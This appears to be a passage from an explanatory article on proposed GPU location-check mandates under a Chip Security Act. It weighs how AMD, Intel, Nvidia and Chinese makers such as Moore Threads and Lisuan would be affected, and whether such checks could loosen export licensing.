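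### Would AMD and Intel face the same rule?

AMD and Intel, like Nvidia, are American companies, and the export rules classify chips by performance, regardless of brand. A mandate covering every gaming GPU would therefore apply to all three, and none could advertise cards without the feature.

A mandate limited to powerful cards would in practice mainly affect Nvidia. AMD's Radeon RX 9070 XT, the fastest gaming card in its 9000 series, can perform about 389 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 389 × 8, or about 3,100, well below the 4,800 threshold. AMD could truthfully advertise the 9070 XT as free of location checks, but the card competes with Nvidia's midrange cards and is much slower than a 5090.

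Nvidia's own alternative for privacy-minded buyers would be the RTX 5080. It scores about 3,600, so it would also be exempt from a rule with a threshold of 4,800, and it is faster than the 9070 XT in most games. Some customers might buy it instead of a 5090 to avoid the checks. Nvidia would earn less from these customers but would not lose them to AMD.

AMD would have the strongest case for selling its cards as "tracking-free" if Nvidia added the feature without a legal requirement. AMD could make the same kind of offer that Sony made against the Xbox One in 2013, and buyers of midrange cards would have a real alternative. A mandate covering all cards would remove that option, so Nvidia has a commercial reason to prefer a common rule to acting alone.

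### How usable are Chinese gaming GPUs?

The trade group had Chinese rivals in mind, but these companies have only recently begun to make gaming cards. Moore Threads released its MTT S80 in 2022. Its rated computing power was high, but immature drivers made many games run badly or not at all. Another company, Lisuan, presented the 7G106 in July 2025 and claimed performance close to Nvidia's RTX 4060, a lower-midrange card from 2023. In December 2025 Moore Threads announced a new gaming design that it said would be 15 times as fast as the S80 in demanding games.

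These are the manufacturers' claims, and average speed is only part of what makes a card usable. Gamers also need drivers that work with hundreds of older games and are updated for new ones. Intel needed years to fix the drivers for its separate graphics cards, despite decades of experience with graphics built into processors. Since 2023, American export restrictions have also limited which factories can make Moore Threads' chips.

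Chinese cards have almost no share of the world market so far, since the rounded shares of Nvidia, AMD and Intel add up to 100 percent. They could attract budget buyers in China, especially if Beijing keeps Nvidia's cards out. A German or American gamer who switched to one because of surveillance worries would have to trust a Chinese company's hardware and drivers instead, and would find a "tracking-free" claim as hard to verify as Nvidia's assurances.

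### Could location checks widen exports?

Supporters of the Chip Security Act, including the companies that wrote to Congress in its favor, reply that reliable checks would help American companies sell more. If the government could check after a sale that the buyer still had the chips, it might approve larger sales to countries such as Malaysia. Nvidia's decision to require location checks for foreign cloud companies suggests that it also sees some commercial value in being able to answer auditors.

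This reply is persuasive for data center GPUs, provided the government relaxes its controls in return. The Act doesn't guarantee that it will, so a cloud company could accept the checks and still wait months for a license.

Few gamers would notice faster export approvals. Some in Brazil or Southeast Asia could benefit if the licensing rule announced in November 2026 applied to the RTX 5090 there and the government exempted cards that could show their location. Chinese gamers would gain most from looser controls, because they can't legally buy the full RTX 5090 without a license, but a check designed to keep powerful chips out of China would not help them get one.
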